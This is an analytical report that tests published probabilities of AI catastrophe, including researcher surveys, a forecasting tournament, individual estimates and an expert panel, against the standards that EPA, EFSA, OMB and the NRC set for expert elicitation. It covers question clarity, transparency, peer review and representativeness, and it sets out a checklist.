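# Do published probabilities of AI catastrophe meet the standards regulators set for expert judgment?

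## What are the published probabilities of AI catastrophe, and why ask whether regulators could use them?

Over the past decade, AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. People in the industry call this probability "p(doom)", and their estimates differ widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, would say only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean the death of every human being. Others mean the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which people survive but no longer control their society. "AI catastrophe" covers all of these and smaller disasters too, so an estimate is hard to interpret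 without knowing which disaster it refers to.

People also cite these numbers in arguments over what governments should do about AI. Regulators in other fields already have standards for when a number based on expert judgment may support a public decision, and we can use those standards to test these numbers.

### Numbers that rest on judgment

All of these figures are subjective probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1, or percentages, that state how likely a person judges an event to be, given what they know. For example, someone who sees a grey sky might put the chance of rain at 70%, while a neighbour who has just seen the weather radar might put it at 20%. They can disagree without either having miscalculated, because they have different information.

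A single probability of catastrophe may not show how much is unknown. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side, blanks on two, and three sides that nobody has looked at. Judging by the three visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. Depending on the unseen sides, the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. One in three is a sensible estimate, but someone who hears only that number can't tell that half the die is unknown. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from what nobody has yet been able to observe.

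Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what then happens. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. One wet day after a 10% forecast doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, so checking calibration requires many forecasts and outcomes. No such record exists for extinction, and people disagree about whether a good record on other questions can substitute for it.

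Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities on a defined question and recording their reasons. For example, a homeowner with an old roof could have three roofers inspect it separately and each write down the probability that it will leak before April, with an explanation. A builder she asks at a party whether the roof will last the winter may well be right, but the roofers' written answers leave a record that her insurer could examine and challenge.

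### Where the figures come from

The published AI figures come from five kinds of source, and only some of them involved anything like the three roofers.

The largest surveys went to researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Other probabilities come from forecasting tournaments, chiefly the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions) spent months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities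 are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but argue that policymakers should not use any of its extinction figures.

Individuals usually just announce a number, as Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, did in a post on X in September 2026. CBS News reported it under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A few people instead split the route to catastrophe into stages, give each a probability and combine them. These estimates are called decomposed models, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known one for the danger from AI systems that seek power.

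Structured panels are the newest source of these probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. This format is called a Delphi study.

| Source | Figure | Event | Deadline |
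|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: Grace and colleagues | 5% (median) | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Tournament: medians as given by Narayanan and Kapoor | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| Individual: Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Decomposed model: Carlsmith | About 5%, later raised to over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
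| Panel: Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% (mean, for "dangerous capabilities" alone) | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion lost, or harm to institutions or rights on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2030 |

The probabilities in the second column are answers to different questions, as the other two columns show. The survey's figure includes the chance that humanity survives under the permanent control of machines, but the tournament's does not, because it defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. On the panel's scale, a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, but the survey's respondents were not estimating the probability of such an event.

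Statements by individuals are even less precise. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that "it is >10% within the next decade". Most readers took this as the chance that AI kills everyone, but grammatically it could also be the chance that AI becomes able to. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% only sounds scientific. She quoted Hubinger's post with its ten-year period, but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, six years too early. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects two more estimates that are hard to compare. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

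Williams's assumption matters to anyone in government. A forecaster who expects the authorities to step in will give a lower number than one who assumes they won't, and only the second number measures the risk of doing nothing. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for both estimates. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, five risks stayed above that level. Most published forecasts don't give both estimates, so readers can't tell how much government action the forecaster assumed.

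Published probabilities can differ even in the causes they cover. The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered disease, according to the organisers' post, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Saeri and colleagues give the tournament forecasters' estimate for AI as roughly 3%, but that is the AI experts' median, and they leave out the superforecasters' estimate, which was about an eighth as large.

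The choice of question alone can change the probability a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers one panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median by 2100 was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. For the same disaster by 2030, with slow progress, the median was 0.08%. The highest of these medians is nearly 800 times the lowest, but they don't contradict each other because the questions differ.

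People still disagree when they answer the same question. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group and a concerned group estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and 25% respectively, a 250-fold difference. Differing definitions explain some of the spread in the headline figures, but much of the rest comes from people disagreeing about the world.

### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

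Hubinger's post followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns, CBS News reported. People who resign over a hunch don't have to explain to anyone how they reached it, because they bear most of the consequences themselves. Much the same is true of a donor who moves money into safety research or a company that holds back its own product.

If a government instead used the same 10% to ban companies from releasing AI models openly, outsiders could no longer download and adapt them. A start-up would lose its business, and a university laboratory would lose its tools. The people affected never shared the hunch, and they are entitled to ask what it is based on.

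Narayanan and Kapoor hold forecasts of extinction to a stricter standard when policymakers use them. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. They remark that someone who offers odds on a horse race need not explain them, because the listener is free to ignore them. But a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation.

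### What could justify a number to a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways in which a forecaster might supply that explanation. One is to use past frequencies. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. There is never one correct class, but the choice might change the insurer's estimate by, say, 20%, which is tolerable. The method works less well the more an event differs from past events. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the real uncertainty is whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these classes bears on that.

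A forecaster can also reason from a model of how something works, if both sides trust the model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, together with some physics, indicate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. A sceptic can check each step of that calculation. For AI, people have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions much shakier than the asteroid ones, and an estimate of computing power doesn't show whether people could control such a system.

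The only remaining basis is the forecaster's judgment, or what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The forecaster shows no working and asks to be trusted because of a track record, which they argue nobody can have for an event like this. They read the reasons that the tournament's forecasters wrote down and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Some of the people who give probabilities would accept that description. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, recently put the risk at 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

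Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a probability based on neither observed frequencies nor a trusted model is such a belief, so it cannot justify a restriction, least of all one that imposes large and uneven burdens. They add that officials may misunderstand what a forecaster means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as a techno-optimist's, which bewildered experts.

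The demand for an explanation is hard to argue with, but it seems to apply in both directions. Katja Grace, who leads the researcher survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that policy decisions are already big bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. A government that leaves AI unregulated has guessed that the harm will be tolerable, and reasonable people can reject that guess too. Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and would often rather they prompt urgent, dedicated analysis than have anyone act on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of explanation falls on whoever wants to restrict others, which is a separate dispute.

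The argument also doesn't show that the AI numbers are useless to a government. Without frequencies or a trusted model, the numbers rest on judgment, but that would make them useless only if judgment alone could never support a public decision. Regulators elsewhere accept experts' judgment under certain conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they ask that every forecast carry a clear account of the process and the evidence, so that policymakers can decide whether it meets their threshold. On that basis they praise the tournament for its transparency and tell policymakers to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' answers, but they don't say where the threshold should be.

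### A narrower question

Regulators already set standards for expert judgment, and this report examines whether the published probabilities of AI catastrophe meet them. The standards concern four things: how the organisers obtained the judgments, whether outsiders can inspect the method and the reasons, whether independent reviewers have examined the work, and whether the people asked cover the range of informed views.

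This question is more modest than whether AI will kill everyone or whether a liberal state may ever act on a guess. An estimate could meet all four conditions and still be badly wrong, or fail them all and happen to be right. But because the conditions concern how people produced an estimate, readers can check each estimate against them today without knowing what AI will do.

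## What do regulators require before they rely on expert judgment?

Regulators often have to decide before the evidence is complete. An environmental agency has to limit soot while scientists still disagree about how many people it kills, and a food authority may need to set a border check for a bacterium that nobody has tracked from the port to the kitchen. In such cases officials ask experts for numerical estimates, and since the 1970s they have developed rules for doing so.

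### Which rules exist and whom they bind

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first tried to turn experts' opinions about air pollution into probabilities in the late 1970s. In EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), agency staff summarized what they had learned since then, the academic literature, and other agencies' practice. The paper states that it represents the task force members' opinions rather than official EPA policy, and that any mandatory wording in it creates no enforceable duty. It also warns that its good practices are "not intended to constitute a prescriptive 'checklist'", because each problem needs its own design. If they are used as a checklist anyway, a missed item is a reason to examine an estimate more closely, not proof that the estimate is worthless.

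In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food and animal feed, and it is mainly the European Commission that decides what to do about them. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) is closer to a manual, with sample letters to experts and three full procedures. EFSA wrote it for its own staff, scientific panels and contractors, and lets them adapt the procedures. EU law calls on EFSA to assess risks in an independent, objective and transparent way, which is a much looser demand than anything in the guidance. The guidance was still in use ten years later, when EFSA commissioned training in its method (Sahlin et al., 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*).

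The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, instructs federal agencies directly, so its instructions carry more weight. Its 2002 information quality guidelines apply to the information those agencies disseminate. As EPA summarises them, this information should be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and more important information has to meet a higher standard. Under OMB's separate rules on peer review, outside reviewers should examine any highly influential information.

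OMB also issues Circular A-4, which tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. The 2003 version calls for a formal, numerical analysis of uncertainty whenever a rule would affect the economy by $1 billion a year or more, and it recommends asking experts where data are missing. OMB (2023) announced a new version that rescinded the 2003 text. Robinson implies in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the new version was later rescinded too, since she notes that a very similar circular on federal programmes was not. If so, the 2003 text, which EPA's task force quoted, would apply again, but an official drafting a rule in late 2026 would be wise to confirm this. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft of the 2023 version for OMB, still calls the circular a durable framework.

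The newest rules come from *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a White House executive order of May 2025. It requires federal agencies to use science that meets nine criteria. Among other things, the science must be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, subject to unbiased peer review and free of conflicts of interest. The order's definition of scientific information is broad enough to include a forecast of AI catastrophe, because it covers models and analyses in fields such as engineering, the behavioural sciences and probability.

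Under one of the order's rules, which could matter a great deal for AI, officials must be open about how likely their scenarios are, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent. The order criticizes a worst-case projection for right whales that could have closed Maine's lobster fishery. An official who wanted to act on a 1% chance of human extinction would have to argue that taking such a chance seriously is not overly precautionary. That argument seems possible to make.

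Outsiders can't use the order to sue the government, and in national security matters it applies only as far as the agency head decides. An agency head who treated a decision about AI as a national security matter could therefore choose not to apply any of it.

According to EPA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more experience with formal expert elicitation than any other federal agency. The commission reserves the method for difficult cases, advising staff to consider it when they can't reasonably obtain data, when the uncertainties are large and significant, when several models fit the evidence, or when someone must judge whether an assumption is cautious enough.

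These instructions apply to agencies and the people who work for them, so a researcher who publishes a probability of AI catastrophe doesn't break them. We can instead ask whether an agency could rely on that probability and still follow its own standards. Those standards set conditions on elicitation, transparency, peer review and representativeness.

### Elicitation: how the organisers obtain the numbers

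EPA's task force counts an exercise as expert elicitation only if it has an unambiguous question, a formal protocol, evidence that the organisers share with every expert, a formal step that turns each expert's belief into a probability, and a numerical answer. The task force adds that meeting all five criteria qualifies an exercise as an elicitation but doesn't guarantee its quality.

The task force checks whether a question is precise enough with what it calls the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the entire past and future could answer it without asking what it meant. In the task force's example, a homeowner wants to know the average concentration of lead in the soil at home. The clairvoyant would have to ask where the property ends, how deep to measure, and whether to include the ground under the paving. Once these details are settled, the question is about the average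 concentration today, in milligrams per kilogram, in the top two inches of unpaved soil within the property's legal boundary.

A clairvoyant could not answer "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" without asking what the question means. "Will AI reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100?" is much clearer, but the clairvoyant might still ask whether deaths from a plague that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help would count as caused by AI.

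The question should also be about facts. The task force leaves value judgments to elected and appointed officials, reasoning that experts have no special authority over them. Toxicologists can estimate how many children a pollutant will harm, but how much the country should pay to prevent that harm is a question of values. Words like "severe" or "existential" can make a question that looks factual depend on a value judgment, unless the organisers define them.

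EFSA lists signs of real expertise, including formal training, relevant experience, published work and references from other experts. It also lists poor signs that are relevant to AI: job title, confidence, prolific output, media presence and the reputation of the person's employer. People with these traits may well be experts, but the traits are not reliable evidence of expertise.

EFSA also separates knowing a subject from knowing how to express uncertainty about it. A microbiologist may understand a bacterium well but be poor at saying how sure she is of its growth rate. EFSA prefers experts with both skills, and if it can't find them, it trains the subject specialists in probability. The distinction matters for AI because the machine learning researchers who know the systems are often not the people who have practised giving probabilities, such as superforecasters.

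The experts should all have the same evidence before the questioning starts. EPA recommends a briefing book with papers from every technically legitimate side of the debate, and the experts can add to it, even with unpublished data. A workshop beforehand lets them discuss the research and practise giving probabilities. The organisers should also test the questions on at least one person, ideally a specialist who won't be on the panel.

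This preparation is meant to counter predictable mistakes that experts make. When people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true answer, the truth should fall outside the range 2% of the time. Across 21 studies that used questions with known answers, it fell outside between 5% and 55% of the time, so the participants, who included experts, were usually far too sure of themselves. People also rely too heavily on the first number they hear. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that 50,000 people a year died in car accidents and told others that 1,000 died by electrocution, then asked both groups about other causes of death. Their answers shifted with the figure they had heard.

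Other errors are harder to measure. People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, perhaps because the rare ones get more publicity. Some people answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea. An expert who has built a reputation on a theory may find it hard to give a number that counts against it.

A trained interviewer can catch some of these errors. In the procedure that the task force describes, at least two people, one who knows the subject and one who knows elicitation, usually visit the expert in private. They talk about what might be pulling the expert towards one answer, agree on exactly what the question covers, and go over the evidence and the common biases. Only then do they ask for numbers, and afterwards they check that the numbers are consistent. Some interviewers bring a spinner with a blue wedge and an orange remainder, and the expert adjusts the wedge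 until landing on blue seems exactly as likely as the event. (This wouldn't help much with extinction. At 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, the wedge would be less than one and a half degrees wide.)

Interviews are expensive, and the task force accepts questionnaires and calls as long as every expert gets the same information. But when someone writes "50%" on a questionnaire, nobody is there to ask whether it is a real estimate or they just didn't know.

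Experts should answer in numbers because people interpret words differently. When members of EPA's Science Advisory Board were asked what "likely" meant, the lowest probability they would call likely varied by a factor of about 10,000 among members. For a quantity, such as deaths per year, the expert should give a range with probabilities attached. For a single event, the task force accepts one probability, since a probability already expresses uncertainty. But as Lohn's half-hidden die showed, readers can't always tell from one probability how little the expert knows, so the expert should also give the reasons and assumptions behind it.

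Some AI estimates multiply several probabilities together, a method the rules also cover. The task force found mixed evidence on whether breaking a question into steps improves the answer, and it warns that a model can give misleading results if it treats connected steps as independent. EFSA accepts that a full elicitation for every number in a model is impractical. After testing which numbers change the result most, its staff may roughly estimate the less influential ones themselves, but EFSA says it is never acceptable to estimate all of them this way. If none of the important numbers has gone through full elicitation, the assessors must warn readers that the conclusions may be unreliable.

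### Transparency: what outsiders can inspect

EPA's task force wants organisers to publish each expert's answer, even when they also publish a combined figure. A panel's average of 5% could mean that every member said 5%, or that half said close to 0% and the other half 10%. The task force also asks for the experts' reasons, especially from those whose answers lie far from the rest, and for an account of how much the experts changed their minds during the process.

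Regulators disagree on whether to name the expert behind each judgment. EPA's task force would list the experts and their employers but keep individual answers anonymous, so that nobody has to defend an unpopular estimate to their boss. The organisers would keep a full record in case an auditor or reviewer needs it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, looks for experts willing to stand behind their judgments in public. Either approach lets outsiders see the range of opinion, which is what a regulator most needs from this condition.

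The task force also wants the organisers to record who chose the experts, what criteria they used, and who declined to take part. The organisers should publish the exact questions, the raw answers and the calculations, and show how the result would change if the answers were combined by another method. Where an outcome might be catastrophic, they should also say how well the answers represent the extremes.

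EFSA splits the documentation into a short report of the results, a technical document detailed enough for the public to review the study, and confidential feedback to each expert. The White House order requires US agencies to release the data and models behind influential scientific information, as far as practicable and with exceptions for security and business secrets. An agency could hardly meet that requirement for a forecast whose author had published a single number without showing how they reached it.

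Reproducibility is a harder requirement to meet. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* divides it into replicability and reproducibility. Anyone with the raw answers can rerun the calculation, but the only way to learn whether a second panel would give similar answers is to ask one. EPA's task force argues that a careful, open elicitation can meet OMB's standard, and cites research in which experts' judgments stayed stable over a reasonable period. That research is reassuring about asking the same experts twice, but it is little evidence that different experts would agree.

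Conflicts of interest are the most awkward part of this condition for AI. EPA's task force wants experts who have no financial conflict and no appearance of partiality. Applied strictly, that would exclude AI company employees who own shares in their employer, and they are often the people who have worked with the newest systems. Other regulators are more lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks experts to declare potential conflicts for the record. EFSA's sample panel on a contaminated food includes an importer of that food, because importers know how the shipments travel. EFSA also accepts that organisers may want to balance interested parties against one another. A reasonable minimum is to tell readers who paid for the study and what each expert stood to gain.

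### Peer review: who checks the work

EPA's task force wants reviewers of an elicitation to examine how the organisers chose and briefed the experts, guarded against bias and analysed the answers. The reviewers are not there "to second-guess the expert judgments". If a panel puts the risk of a reactor leak at 2%, a favourable review means only that the organisers elicited that figure properly, and the reviewers may still disagree with it.

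The reviewers should include specialists in the subject and specialists in elicitation. Panel members cannot be reviewers, which may be a problem in a small field where most of the qualified people are on the panel. The task force also suggests a review of the protocol before the interviews begin, while the organisers can still fix a bad question.

After the review, the task force asks the organisers to summarise the reviewers' comments and state what they did about each, including any changes they chose not to make. Publication in a journal meets this requirement only in part, because many journals keep the reviewers' comments private. Readers then know that the work was reviewed, but not what the reviewers objected to.

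### Representativeness: a sample of the profession or the range of views?

EPA's task force says an elicitation should "reflect the range of credible scientific judgments", however many or few people hold each one. The task force rejects the idea that a representative panel must mirror the profession the way a good opinion poll mirrors the voters.

Suppose that ninety out of a hundred engineers think a dam is safe and ten think the ground beneath it could slip. A random sample of six would miss all ten about half the time. A regulator would want at least one of the ten on the panel, because they may know something about the ground that the others don't. But because the regulator chose the panel to include the minority view, two of its six members holding that view wouldn't mean that a third of engineers do, let alone that the chance of a slip is one in three. The task force quotes the researcher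 David Keith's warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct.

This explains why the panels are so small. An informal survey of 38 elicitations found that nearly 60% used six to eight experts, and the largest used 24. US law also encourages small panels, because an agency generally has to apply to OMB before it puts the same questions to more than nine outsiders. By this standard, a sample as large as the 2,778 respondents in the survey by Grace and colleagues is neither necessary nor sufficient. A panel of eight could cover the range of views better than thousands of people from one profession.

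Sampling does matter if the organisers claim to report what a whole field believes. The task force says this may take more experts and extra steps, and mentions the idea of a wider survey of the scientific community before or after the elicitation. To claim that informed views run from 0.1% to 25%, organisers need experts who cover the range of those views. If they claim instead that the median researcher says 5%, they need a sample that resembles the profession, and some check on whether the people who didn't answer would have answered differently.

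Under the mandate for EFSA's guidance, the choice of experts should also be neutral and comprehensive, and cover all the relevant expertise. In practice, staff draw up a grid with the kinds of knowledge they need down the side and industry, government and academia across the top, then look for people to fill it. EFSA allows organisers to ask experts to recommend other experts, but only alongside other methods, because recommendations tend to stay within one network. That seems a real danger with AI risk, because many of the people who think about it full-time know one another.

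The weak point is the word "credible". Somebody has to decide which views are credible enough to include, and people in AI disagree about that too. Some researchers regard extinction from AI as science fiction, and some of those who fear it think the sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments. An organiser who leaves out either group largely determines the result. EPA's task force has no formula for making this choice, but it recommends an open selection process. For controversial subjects, it suggests inviting nominations from the public, so that outsiders can at least see any imbalance.

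### How it worked for deaths from fine particles

EPA's best-known attempt to do all this concerned fine particles, pollution small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Studies had linked them to early death, but scientists disagreed about how much of the link was causal and whether very low levels did any harm. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences urged EPA to include these uncertainties in its main calculations, using both data and expert judgment.

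EPA and OMB began with a pilot. According to EPA's task force, it had to be finished within a year, in time for a rule on diesel engines, so the organisers dropped the workshops and took their experts from two existing Academy panels. External reviewers examined the methods. Despite the shortcuts, EPA then included the pilot's results in its analyses of two regulations.

For the full study, EPA widened its search for experts by counting publications to find scientists who could nominate them and by taking nominations from the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit. This brought in people from toxicology and clinical research, whom the earlier approach had underrepresented. Twelve experts took part, with workshops before and after the interviews.

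The organisers asked each expert several questions about the causal relationship between particles and death, rather than just how many people the particles kill. They asked what shape the relationship has, such as a straight line or a curve with a threshold below which the particles do no harm. They also asked how large the effect is, with upper and lower bounds, and whether studies that follow people for years would pick up deaths caused by a few days of heavy pollution.

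EPA then used each expert's answers to calculate how many deaths a new air quality standard would prevent in 2020. It plotted the twelve results separately, labelled A to L, next to results from two large epidemiological studies. The central estimates on that chart range from 1,200 to 12,700 deaths avoided.

The chart appeared in EPA's analysis of the costs and benefits of the 2006 standard, and the agency used the findings again in 2007 for a proposed ozone standard. Following the Academy's advice, EPA clearly marked which estimates came from data and which from judgment. It also considered whether to replace its main estimate, which came from one of the epidemiological studies, with the experts' figures. But the task force says EPA's elicitations in general improved its assessments and were "not directly used to support a regulatory decision", so even in this model case the experts' numbers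 informed the analysis accompanying the rule but were not the reason for it.

In 2003, before the full study began, the American Bar Association told OMB that where the science is too uncertain, probabilities from expert elicitation or Delphi methods are guesses that risk a "false sense of precision". It wanted agencies to use such methods sparingly and to disclose every case. The fine-particle chart addresses the worry about precision fairly well, because readers can see from the tenfold spread that the matter isn't settled. The objection would have been stronger if EPA had published only an average of the twelve experts' estimates.

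The review of the full study is easier to criticise. The task force reports that leading particle scientists, EPA's management and OMB all examined the study. EPA sponsored it and OMB had helped run the pilot, so only the scientists look independent. This account of the review also comes from EPA itself.

### When elicitation is the wrong tool

The particle experts had years of health data to interpret. EPA's task force thinks elicitation works well when there is a body of knowledge but no agreement on what it means, including for questions that depend on uncertain future events. An elicitation may not be worthwhile if there is too little evidence for experts to form a judgment. The task force also advises against one when the problem is more political than technical, or when the people affected won't accept the findings as legitimate.

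A central question in the dispute is whether there is enough evidence about AI catastrophe for experts to judge its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say there is too little, since they think the forecasters' written reasons amount to speculation. Their opponents could reply that researchers can already test AI systems for dangerous abilities and observe how they behave. The task force offers one encouraging precedent. In the 1970s, analysts used elicitation to estimate the potential microbial impact of a Mars landing, although nobody had past data on it or expected to get any. The task force considers the exercise a success, but suspects it worked because it was technical and few people had a stake in it. AI, by contrast, has many stakeholders who disagree bitterly.

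How rigorous an elicitation must be depends on how the number will be used. The task force ranks the possible uses, from identifying research needs, through setting research priorities and making ordinary regulatory decisions, up to major decisions with an impact above $100 million. The quality of the elicitation should rise at each step. The task force warns against reusing a figure produced for a minor purpose in a more important decision, which could easily happen to a survey answer that ends up in a legislative hearing. A rigorous elicitation can take several years, and EPA's own have cost between $200,000 and $2 million, which is a lot for an academic team but little compared with a rule that would cost an industry billions.

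### The checklist

The tests below restate these requirements as questions to ask about any published probability of AI catastrophe. A regulator might accept several failed tests in an estimate that only helps to set research priorities, but very few in one that supports a ban.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Could someone who knew the whole future answer the question, including its deadline and its assumptions about policy, without asking what it meant? |
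| Elicitation | Did the organisers choose people for relevant knowledge, by stated criteria, and prepare them to give probabilities? |
| Elicitation | Did every expert receive the same balanced file of evidence? |
| Elicitation | Did the organisers follow a written protocol, tried out in advance, that guards against known biases? |
| Elicitation | Did the experts give numbers, with ranges for quantities, and confirm them afterwards? |
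| Transparency | Can outsiders see each individual judgment, with or without a name? |
| Transparency | Can they read the reasons behind the judgments, especially the extreme ones? |
| Transparency | Can they rerun the calculations from the published data? |
| Transparency | Can they see who paid, who chose the experts, who declined and what interests the experts had? |
| Peer review | Did people independent of the sponsor and the panel review the method, including specialists in elicitation? |
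| Peer review | Did the organisers publish a written reply to the reviewers? |
| Representativeness | Do the people asked cover the range of informed views and the relevant disciplines, and come from more than one network? |
| Representativeness | If the result claims to show what a profession believes, does the sample support that claim? |

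## Do surveys of machine learning researchers meet the conditions?

The 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity that newspapers reported came from the 2023 round of a survey that AI Impacts also ran in 2016, 2022 and 2024. The 2023 results are still the newest from this survey. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they don't seem to have appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, but a regulator can't use that policy preference as a probability.

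### The 2023 answers

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six publication venues and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. The organisers sent at least four reminders and offered everyone $50, because people in a pilot replied more often when they were paid. The organisers estimated that the median respondent needed 16 minutes.

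Nearly all respondents answered a general question, with instructions to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Almost all of them also answered one of three more direct questions, which the organisers assigned at random.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
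|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that outperform people at every task have an "extremely bad" effect in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

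The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. A journalist could fairly report the answers to the second question as 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean), so a regulator should ask for both, along with the spread of answers.

In the last row of the table, people asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher median and mean than people asked the plainer question about extinction from AI advances. Yet the probability can't be higher, because any extinction caused by losing control of an AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views, and chance would rarely produce a three-point gap between means in groups this large. The 2022 survey had the same pattern.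 This is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers in a way the facts don't justify. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that the result is robust anyway. Every version had a median of at least 5%, so researchers as a group put the overall risk at 5% or more. That seems right, but a regulator calculating expected harm still doesn't know whether to use 5% or 10%, and using 10% would double the estimate.

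Other framing effects in the survey were much larger. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The team treats such gaps as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something far smaller, because a group of college graduates gave far lower answers in a "1-in-X" format. Grace replies that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

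### The charge of bias

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Here 85% of the researchers didn't answer, so the bias could be large.

On the general question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. That is about 1,560 people, or 8.5% of those with working addresses. The true share could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the researchers who didn't answer shared that view, to 94%, if all of them did. A more precise estimate needs an argument that the researchers who didn't answer resemble those who did, and they would have to resemble them quite closely. If 48% of those who didn't answer gave a chance of at least 5%, instead of 58%, the median for the whole population would drop below 5%, though perhaps not far below.

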